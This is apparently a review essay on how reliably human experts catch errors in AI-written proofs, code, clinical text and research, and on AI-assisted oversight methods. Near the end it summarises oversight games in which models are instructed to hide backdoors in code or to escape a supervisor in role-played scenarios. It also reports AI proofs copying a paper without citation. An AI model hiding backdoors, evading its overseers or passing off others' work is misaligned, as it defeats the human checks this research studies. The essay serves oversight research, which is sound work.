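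None of these experiments compared busy reviewers with unhurried ones, so the effect of workload is mostly a guess. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already seen errors checked more. Leaving text unchecked could be carelessness, or experienced users may know which passages need checking.

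How well experts catch errors also depends on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than the physicians did with the patient messages. A garbled word in a transcript often stands out, and someone who was present can remember what the patient said. The paper warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to think of what is missing. A test that plants only false statements is therefore a poor measure of how well experts catch omissions. If errors are rarer at work than in these trials, experts will probably miss a larger share of them there.

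### Does long use of AI weaken experts' skill?

An expert who relies on AI for years may lose some of the ability needed to check it. This would be more serious than deference, because removing the AI or adding a warning would not restore the skill. Much of the concern still rests on opinion. In the review *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, the warning that trainees may accept answers too early comes from viewpoint articles and surveys.

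Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from colonoscopy that experts' unaided skills may fade after they start using AI. Experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before the centres began using it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The patients were different in the two periods and the endoscopists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. Colonoscopy is also a visual search task, and reading an argument or a treatment plan may depend on skills that fade at a different rate.

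Researchers could look for such a loss by having judges read an anchor set without AI help in every round, and recording how much each judge used AI between rounds. A fall in d′ among heavy users but not among light users would suggest a loss of skill, but would not prove it, since people who were less sure of themselves may have chosen to use AI more. A hospital that introduces an AI tool in some departments a year before others could provide a fairer comparison.

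Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 32% of participants had never used generative AI. In a similar trial by Everett and colleagues, which recruited physicians only a few months after the first appeared, 8% had never used it.

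## Specialists checking AI proofs, code and research

The physicians and teachers in these experiments were mostly checking work they could have done themselves. A mathematician reading an AI proof of a new theorem may be checking something that would have taken them months to find, if they had found it at all. An expert in that position can miss an error because the work is too difficult or too long, even if they don't trust the AI and have no first answer to anchor them.

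### The argument that checking is easier

The usual reason for optimism about experts supervising AI is that checking work is easier than producing it. Someone may need an hour to find the last word in a crossword and a second to see that it fits. Proofs seem to work the same way. Finding the steps may take an idea that nobody has had in 40 years, but the reader only has to check that each step follows from earlier ones. If this were true of intellectual work in general, experts could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves.

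Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, argues that even in mathematics, checking a paper at the frontier may not be much easier than writing it. In his field, analytic number theory, a proof can run to scores of pages, and one wrong minus sign can invalidate the theorem. He imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. To find the flawed one, he would have to read all 100, and he might still miss a subtle error.

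Kontorovich concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. That conclusion is too strong, since mathematicians already rely on a literature that contains errors. He answers that readers of human papers have learned which signs of care to trust, and that 100 papers from one source offer no such signs. Errors also accumulate when results build on one another. If someone uses 20 of the system's theorems without reading the proofs, the chance that all 20 are right is 82%. If they first read all the proofs and catch half of the flawed papers, the chance rises only to about 90%.

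Mathematicians can miss errors in their own proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 mathematics papers whose authors posted them online and later corrected a total of 109 errors. In one case the authors conceded that they no longer knew whether their main result was true. These papers can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other errors the authors caught before posting or still haven't found.

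Longer proofs are harder to check, even when only one step is wrong, partly because judges also doubt some of the correct steps. A judge who wrongly suspects 1% of correct steps will raise about three false objections in a proof of 300 steps, and has only a 5% chance of raising none. Each objection takes time to settle. After settling several in the proof's favour, a tired judge may well let the real error pass.

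Checking a proof also requires looking back further than the previous line, because many steps use something from pages earlier. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an attempted solution to an olympiad problem. An early result was that a certain set of numbers can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} is a counterexample. A reader who remembers the early result only roughly will probably accept the later step. Barkallah and colleagues argue that a proof is easy to check when it consists of short parts that each state exactly what they assume and prove. Most proofs aren't written like that, and AI proofs are the least likely to be.

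### Competition proofs and the 90.4%

The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) were working well within their abilities. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the last stage of selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs by six AI models as correct or incorrect. The problems came from similar competitions, and about 84% were at high-school level. The judges could see an official solution when there was one. They worked quickly, each averaging about 15 verdicts a day for four weeks, and marked 43% of the proofs correct.

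A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of those. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a judge is wrong. If each judge errs on a share *p* of the proofs, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives a *p* of about 5%, which they consider low for such a difficult task.

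The estimate depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose 5% of the proofs contain a flaw so well hidden that no judge would see it at this pace. Both judges wrongly accept these proofs, so they agree. For overall agreement to be 90.4%, each judge must also err on about 5% of the remaining proofs, which makes the total error rate about 10%. The agreement rate is the same as it would be without the hidden flaws, because a flaw that both judges miss never causes a disagreement.

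The judges may not have been fully independent. After several hundred proofs, the grading page began to show a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's model o4-mini. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often as they had before the lists were added, so the lists apparently didn't sway them towards its conclusions. But if both judges of a proof read the same list, they could still overlook the same unlisted flaw.

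The 5% also mixes misses with false alarms. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements, and most came from an error that one of the judges had overlooked. If all of them did, and 57% of the proofs were flawed, the share *m* of flawed proofs that a judge misses follows from

0.57 × 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.096

The miss rate is then about 9%, still assuming independence. The judges could also decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted. This is sensible for collecting reliable labels, but it removes some of the proofs they are most likely to misjudge.

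*The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) compares a human baseline of 90.4% with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that graded the same kind of proof. Both figures measure agreement with human labels, not accuracy. The corpus's own estimate is that the judges were right about 95% of the time. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that matches 85.4% of them is right about 89% of the time. Because both figures understate accuracy, the comparison is less unfair than it looks. Neither figure shows how often the model and the people accept the same flawed proof.

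### First Proof

The First Proof project moved closer to the limit of what experts can do. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published its first batch in *First Proof*, ten questions that had come up in their own research and whose answers they had not yet published. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system for about a week before the answers came out. Nobody formally graded the attempts, so judging which were correct was left to online discussion.

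OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's attempt as a "fast sprint". For some problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. This selection can make the remaining errors harder to find, much as training for approval can. People discard attempts in which they notice a mistake, so if they select a flawed proof, they have usually missed its flaw.

The second batch was much better controlled. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. A technical fault kept one system from producing anything on one problem, leaving 39 AI proofs. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs, three for each problem. Two or three of them judged each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined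 their reports into one decision. The editors passed 17 proofs, rating five essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

Checking a proof was clearly faster than producing one here. Two mathematicians had spent four to five months of serious effort on the sixth problem, which concerns lattices, while the referees judged the AI proofs of it at a two-day meeting. But someone had already proved the theorem, and several reports compare the AI's argument with the human one, which referees couldn't do for an open problem.

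The referees also didn't have to know whether every claim was true. One AI proof relied on a lemma so strong that even a slightly weaker version would settle a form of an open conjecture. The referees couldn't have said whether the lemma was true, but they could reject the proof because it gave no valid argument for the lemma. Proofs have this advantage over most other work because they must justify every step, whereas a treatment plan may be sound even if its author gives no reasons.

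Some errors needed a specialist who knew the literature to catch them. One system cited a theorem that was nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. Another proof, about an equation with random noise, needed a property to hold everywhere but cited a result that guarantees it only *almost everywhere*, meaning that exceptions are possible but have probability zero. All three referees rejected this proof too, and the editors remarked that the error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

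One proof about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra, relied on a key fact that was wrongly described as already in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work, and they spent a lot of time thinking about how to do it. They then debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. To know whether such a proof can be repaired, a judge may have to work out the missing part.

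Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to handle the routine parts of these proofs in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". A judge who divided two hours evenly among 12 pages would spend most of that time on the routine parts and too little on the hardest steps. Correct proofs could also be hard to check. One referee rated a proof of the lattice problem essentially flawless but found its arguments so interleaved that checking it line by line was quite difficult. A less patient or less expert judge might have rejected it.

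### What the referees' agreement is worth

The referees rarely disagreed about the outcome. The editors' summaries describe two disagreements, one between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" and the other over the matroid proof, but in both cases the referees agreed on whether the proof should pass.

Barkallah and colleagues later needed a set of proofs with known errors to test automatic checkers. They left out one of the four systems because its proofs had too many errors, which left 29 proofs. From these they kept 16, the three that every referee had rated essentially flawless and the 13 that every referee had found seriously flawed. The editors had also failed exactly 13 of the 29, so it seems that no referee would have passed any of the failed proofs.

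This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the referees' miss rate was zero. Their own verdicts are the labels, so an error that all of them missed in one of the 17 proofs that passed would not show up in any of these figures. They also worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification, although the organisers told them to reach their own verdicts.

A better measure is how many individual errors one referee found and another missed. The 13 flawed proofs contain 24 recorded errors. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 merge the referees' reports into this list and note who had raised each error. From a record like that, researchers can estimate how many errors nobody found, with a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake:

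estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Suppose referee A finds eight errors and referee B finds six, with four on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B presumably found half of all errors, which puts the estimated total at 12. Together they found ten, so an estimated two remain that neither found. This again assumes independence. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimate will be too low. It can also be too high if referees, like the journal reviewers described earlier, stop listing errors after finding a fatal one, because they may then report different errors even though each could have found them all.

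The same habit leaves the list of 24 errors incomplete, but Barkallah and colleagues treat it as complete when they score automatic checkers. A checker that finds a real error no referee mentioned is therefore counted as raising a false alarm. Another problem, when testing people, is that only three of the 16 proofs are correct. A judge who rejected every proof would be right on 13 of the 16, or 81%, while a careful judge who wrongly rejected one correct proof would have a false alarm rate of 33%.

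First Proof has since completed a third batch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that five systems passed nine, seven, four, three and none of its ten problems. The survey warns against pooling the second and third batches, because the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the results can't show whether the referees caught as large a share of the errors as before. Giving the new referees some of the old proofs would help, but this is harder than with treatment plans because the old verdicts are public and few people are qualified to judge any one of these proofs. The organisers of the second batch needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem.

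### Code

People can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a proof written in prose. A single failed test shows that something is wrong, even if the tester doesn't understand the code. Passing tests prove much less, because the program could still fail in cases nobody tried.

In the two code studies described earlier, the programmers in *FindTheFlaws* accepted 2% of the flawed programs, while the students in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted between 30% and 48%. The studies differed in their bugs, reviewers and problems, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most. But the students' programs were at most 384 tokens long, a few dozen lines, so length alone can't explain why they accepted so many flawed ones.

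Larger programs are harder to review because checking each line separately is not enough. Every line can do what it appears to do while the program breaks a requirement that is written in another file or was never written down. For example, if the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to delete a record, there is no faulty line to find. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the program. Ten parts can conflict in 45 pairs, and 100 parts in 4,950. Good programmers limit this by keeping the parts separate and stating what each one expects, much as Barkallah and colleagues propose for proofs. Reviewers will therefore probably miss a larger share of errors in large AI-written programs than in short ones, unless the code is well divided and has good tests.

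### Judging research

A correct proof may not be the advance that someone claims it is. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the Erdős problems, had not known of those papers. He called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the announcement. Checking the mathematics line by line would not have revealed that the results were not new.

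Mathematicians still have to judge whether a formally proved result matters, as SiliconANGLE noted when OpenAI's Astra model produced ten results with formal proofs in 2026. Originality can also be hard to judge. In First Proof's second batch, three AI systems gave acceptable proofs for a problem about folded strips, and all three closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had posed the problem. Two of them didn't cite the paper, although both reused even its labels. A referee who didn't know the paper might have praised the argument as original.

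Experts also agree less about the value of an argument than about its correctness. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded AI answers to research-level problems they had written themselves. When other judges regraded some of the answers, they agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time, but less consistently on questions such as whether the answer contained a useful insight. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what mathematicians find useful. If they are right, such questions have no correct label, so a judge's miss rate on them is undefined.

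Other parts of a research judgement do have right answers, and experts can miss them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience asked an AI system questions about papers they had written, so few people could be better qualified to judge the answers. They first commented freely on what was wrong, then went through a checklist based on errors the research team had seen before.

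All ten experts noticed without help that the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, such as a wrong author, journal or page number. With the checklist, eight experts reported such details according to the study's table, though its text names only five. One expert had spotted an error before using the checklist only because it was in the expert's own name. The checklist turned up few new factual mistakes about the papers' content, perhaps because the experts had already found most of them.

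The experts presumably knew, or could easily have looked up, who wrote their papers and where they appeared. They missed the false details because they weren't looking at them, and the checklist replaced their judgement with a procedure. Using a checklist takes little effort and is probably worth copying, but it can only help with kinds of error that someone has thought to list. It would not help a referee decide whether an unproved claim about matroids is true.

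The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had not established beforehand which answers were flawed, so they could not calculate a miss rate or tell whether the checklist led to false alarms. The same experts read the same answers twice, and some would probably have found more errors the second time even without the checklist. The system was built on Mixtral, an open model from 2023, and newer models may invent fewer citations. A stronger test would use answers with known errors and have one group read them twice with the checklist and another twice without it.

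## Judging with the help of AI

Experts can now ask a second AI system to look for errors in the first one's work, which is a more powerful aid than a checklist. If researchers forbid this in a test, they may not be testing review as people practise it, but if they allow it, they can't tell how much of the result is due to the experts. They therefore need two series of measurements, one of *aided* and one of *unaided* judging.

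Suppose a hospital gives its physicians an AI checker that comments on every treatment plan, and researchers measure these miss rates over three model generations:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unaided | 30% | 45% | 60% |

The aided series shows that the hospital's review still works as well as it did. But the review increasingly depends on the checker, since the unaided series shows that physicians would now miss three times as many errors without it. The hospital would want to know this before it replaces the checker or a new model starts making errors that the checker misses.

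The aided series is harder to interpret because the checker usually changes between rounds too. A steady miss rate of 20% may mean that a better checker has made up for errors that are harder to see. A few physicians can keep using the old checker for one round to show how much the new one changes the results. Researchers should also measure the checker's own miss rate, because physicians who just repeat its verdicts will have the same miss rate and contribute nothing. The fairest comparison in each round is to randomly assign physicians to judge the same plans with or without help, though this doubles the number of verdicts.

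### Chat with an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested the most basic kind of help in a simplified form of sandwiching. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

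| Right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants cross-examined the model by asking about each answer choice separately, restarting the conversation to see whether it would give the same answers, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story.

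The gains were large, but they came from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because the two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about people who know less than the model, but in a test of experts they would be the most interesting participants. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. The model was far weaker than current ones, so the figures are out of date.

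Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied the transcripts to find where the gains came from. On exam questions, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one, and participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

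This evidence is indirect. People probably talk longer about hard questions, so long conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if talking helped. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the stories, which participants had not read. For the stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success.

If they are right about the exam questions, though, the benefit will shrink as models improve. Say a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and otherwise accepts the answer of a model that is right 60% of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, together they are right on

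40% + 60% × 60% = 76%

of the questions, 16 points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they are right on 97%, a gain of only two points. The person also catches errors only on questions they could have answered anyway. Once the model's remaining errors are all on other questions, the person catches none.

### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering difficult questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people using it 69%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In another version, people also saw model-written arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

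The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. The participants were 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. For each one, they went through these steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each answer is right.
2. Read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers are right most of the time but not always, and revise the estimate.
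3. Research the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and give a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received guidelines from GPT-4, a list of questions to look into when checking its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants and 75% for GPT-4. Despite their research, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. The guidelines may have been too poor to help. Experts reviewed the guidelines for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

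Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

That is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers. Someone who finds nothing should then be about 81% confident. But confidence in the exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence across all wrong answers should fall to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants read too much into finding nothing. With only 12 wrong answers, a few misleading web pages could also have contributed.

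Checking made these people more certain, which differs from the automation bias of a reader who doesn't check at all. Giving judges more time may therefore not lower their miss rate if they have already seen the AI's conclusion. Specialists should be less vulnerable because they know better what would count against an answer, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Written critiques and debates

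Researchers can have a model point out possible errors instead of leaving people to question it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave model-written critiques to people looking for flaws in AI answers. With the critiques, people found more flaws in about the same time. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more of the serious ones. They rated the answers lower too, perhaps because they saw them more accurately, or perhaps because a list of complaints makes any answer look worse. Measuring d′ on both flawed and correct answers would have separated these two explanations.

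*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code, using CriticGPT, the OpenAI code reviewer mentioned earlier. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with natural bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in training data, most of it not code, that earlier raters had called "flawless".

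However, CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of these invented bugs. This is a serious weakness because if a helper invents a bug in 30% of correct programs and reviewers believe a third of these reports, their false alarm rate rises by up to ten percentage points. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and passed on fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they contributed more by removing false reports than by finding more bugs.

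The two test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so they can't be used to measure the false alarm rate. An earlier rater had noticed the natural bugs, so they are a poor sample of the errors that people miss.

A *debate* uses a second AI to expose what the first leaves out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argue for different answers over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. A debater that makes a false claim risks losing if the other can refute it.

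Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than advice from a single model that argued for the right answer only half the time. That is a weak baseline, because a judge who always followed such advice would do no better than guessing. Current models are right much more often, so accepting their answers is a far stronger baseline. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a method like debate helped human judges more than just seeing a leading model's preferred answer.

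### Evidence instead of a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people can do better if the AI helper doesn't show them its conclusion. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with web search judged each sentence, as did several hired raters who were not specialists. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%.

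Jain and colleagues had the AI judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Taking the raters' verdict on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict brought their accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from the sources worked better:

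| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Raters who saw only the evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The improvement in cases where the AI was wrong could be due to chance, but the evidence did no apparent harm. Using the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

Part of that last gain probably came from practice. The raters with evidence worked later than the unaided raters behind the 89.3%, and many people in the pool had done the task before. In a later round, a system with unaided raters reached 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Aided and unaided judges therefore need to work in the same period and have similar experience, or researchers may attribute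 to the AI an improvement that came from practice.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They tested two kinds of help on 416 hired raters. In one, the model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in those it was confident about. Each result below is the most common answer among three raters:

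| | Right overall | Right where the model alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Sonnet got about 35 in every 100 questions wrong. Of those 35, unaided raters got about 13 right and aided raters only about seven. Aided raters got more questions right where Sonnet was also right, so overall accuracy differed little between the two groups. But those gains are of little use to someone who employs raters to catch the model's mistakes.

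The results for unsafe plans come closest to measuring a miss rate. Unaided raters missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, and raters with help missed 18.8% or 15.1%. Raters with help also accepted more of the safe plans, so they may only have become less willing to call a plan unsafe.

Raters often overlooked the right answer even when Sonnet listed it. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. They may have found the same wrong answer more convincing.

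Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused these changes. They also sorted the questions by answers the models gave on their own, not by the advice raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. That might explain some of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those sets when Sonnet helped, but it can't explain the results for unsafe plans.

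### When helper and author make the same mistakes

A second AI system is most useful as a checker if it makes different mistakes from the system that wrote the work. *Error consistency*, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) build on in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, shows how far this is true:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

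Two models agree on a question here if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the error consistency is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so the helper is wrong on 55% of the questions that the author gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

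Goel and colleagues refine this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities the models assign to each answer. They find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. When they had models grade other models' answers without an answer key, the graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

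These were models from 2024, and the trend may have changed since then. But Shi and colleagues also found in 2026 that Sonnet's errors correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than human errors did with model errors (0.41). A person can therefore add something that a second model doesn't, as long as they form their own opinion rather than copy the first model's.

Shared mistakes can turn a useful helper into a harmful one. Suppose physicians catch 60% of errors unaided, and their AI checker flags 80% of errors. They act on 90% of the correct flags, but catch only 30% of the errors that it doesn't flag, because its silence reassures them. Their miss rate is

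0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%

which is much better than 40% without help. Now suppose that the next author model makes more errors of the kind that the checker makes too, so that the checker flags only 40% of them:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70% = 46%

The physicians would now catch more errors without the checker than with it, although their behavior has not changed. The mammogram readers described earlier were more likely to miss a cancer when their AI tool had overlooked it, which suggests that such false reassurance is a real danger.

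*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller ones checked AI-written proofs of competition problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs. The main score is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a model that accepted everything would get 50%. The models scored between 76.6% and 87.7%, with the smaller ones at most about ten points behind the leading ones.

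The smaller models fell behind mainly because they missed more errors. Their miss rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. They sometimes repeated the flawed argument and declared it valid, or filled a gap in the proof themselves without reporting it. Very strict instructions nearly eliminated misses in most models but also made them reject many correct proofs, as lowering the threshold for flagging an error would.

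Combining instructions worked better. Naik and colleagues had a model judge each proof 12 times, using several sets of instructions, and accepted the proof only if at least eight verdicts were positive. This raised the smaller models' scores by up to nine points, and some matched the leading models.

These results are compatible with those of Goel and colleagues, who compared models' own answers. A model may still detect a faulty step in another model's written proof even if it would have chosen the same wrong answer. It is less likely to detect an error in a treatment plan that gives no reasons if both models make the same mistake about a drug. People also labeled the proofs, and they may miss some of the same errors as the checkers.

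### The gap between supervisor and model

If errors become harder to catch as models improve, it would be useful to predict how fast. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approach this through games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Both players are language models. Each has a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

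1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. This is the Rasch model in different units, with 400 points equal to about 2.3 logits.

Engels and colleagues also use each model's Chatbot Arena rating to measure its general ability, and estimate how much that ability helps in each role of each game. In their framework, a model below a certain level can't play at all, and above another level further ability adds nothing. Between those levels, skill rises linearly with general ability, at a rate that may differ between Guards and Houdinis. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore become a larger or smaller gap in skill at a particular game.

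They then calculate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which in turn supervised a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Two steps with an 80% chance each succeed together 64% of the time, which is better than a single large step with a 50% chance. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points are:

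| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than it looks beside the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

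None of these figures can be used as the success rate of human experts. Chatbot Arena rates only chatbots, so experts have no rating on its scale. A pharmacist might write worse poems and computer programs than an old chatbot and still recognise a dangerous dose that a much newer one recommends. Experts can also run a test, ask a colleague or spend a week on a problem. But they can't hand over to a more capable version of themselves at the next step, as the models do in the calculation.

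More capable models can also win a game more often without making errors that are harder to see. They won Backdoor Code more often as Houdinis, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a more capable model. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to deceive, whereas most errors in a treatment plan are presumably accidents.

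Researchers could still borrow the method by having the same experts judge outputs from several model generations, with and without AI help, and plotting the share of errors they catch against each model's ability. Separate lines for aided and unaided judging would show whether help slows the decline in the share of errors caught as models improve. Extending either line to models that don't exist yet would remain risky, because researchers can't tell from a few generations where it might bend.
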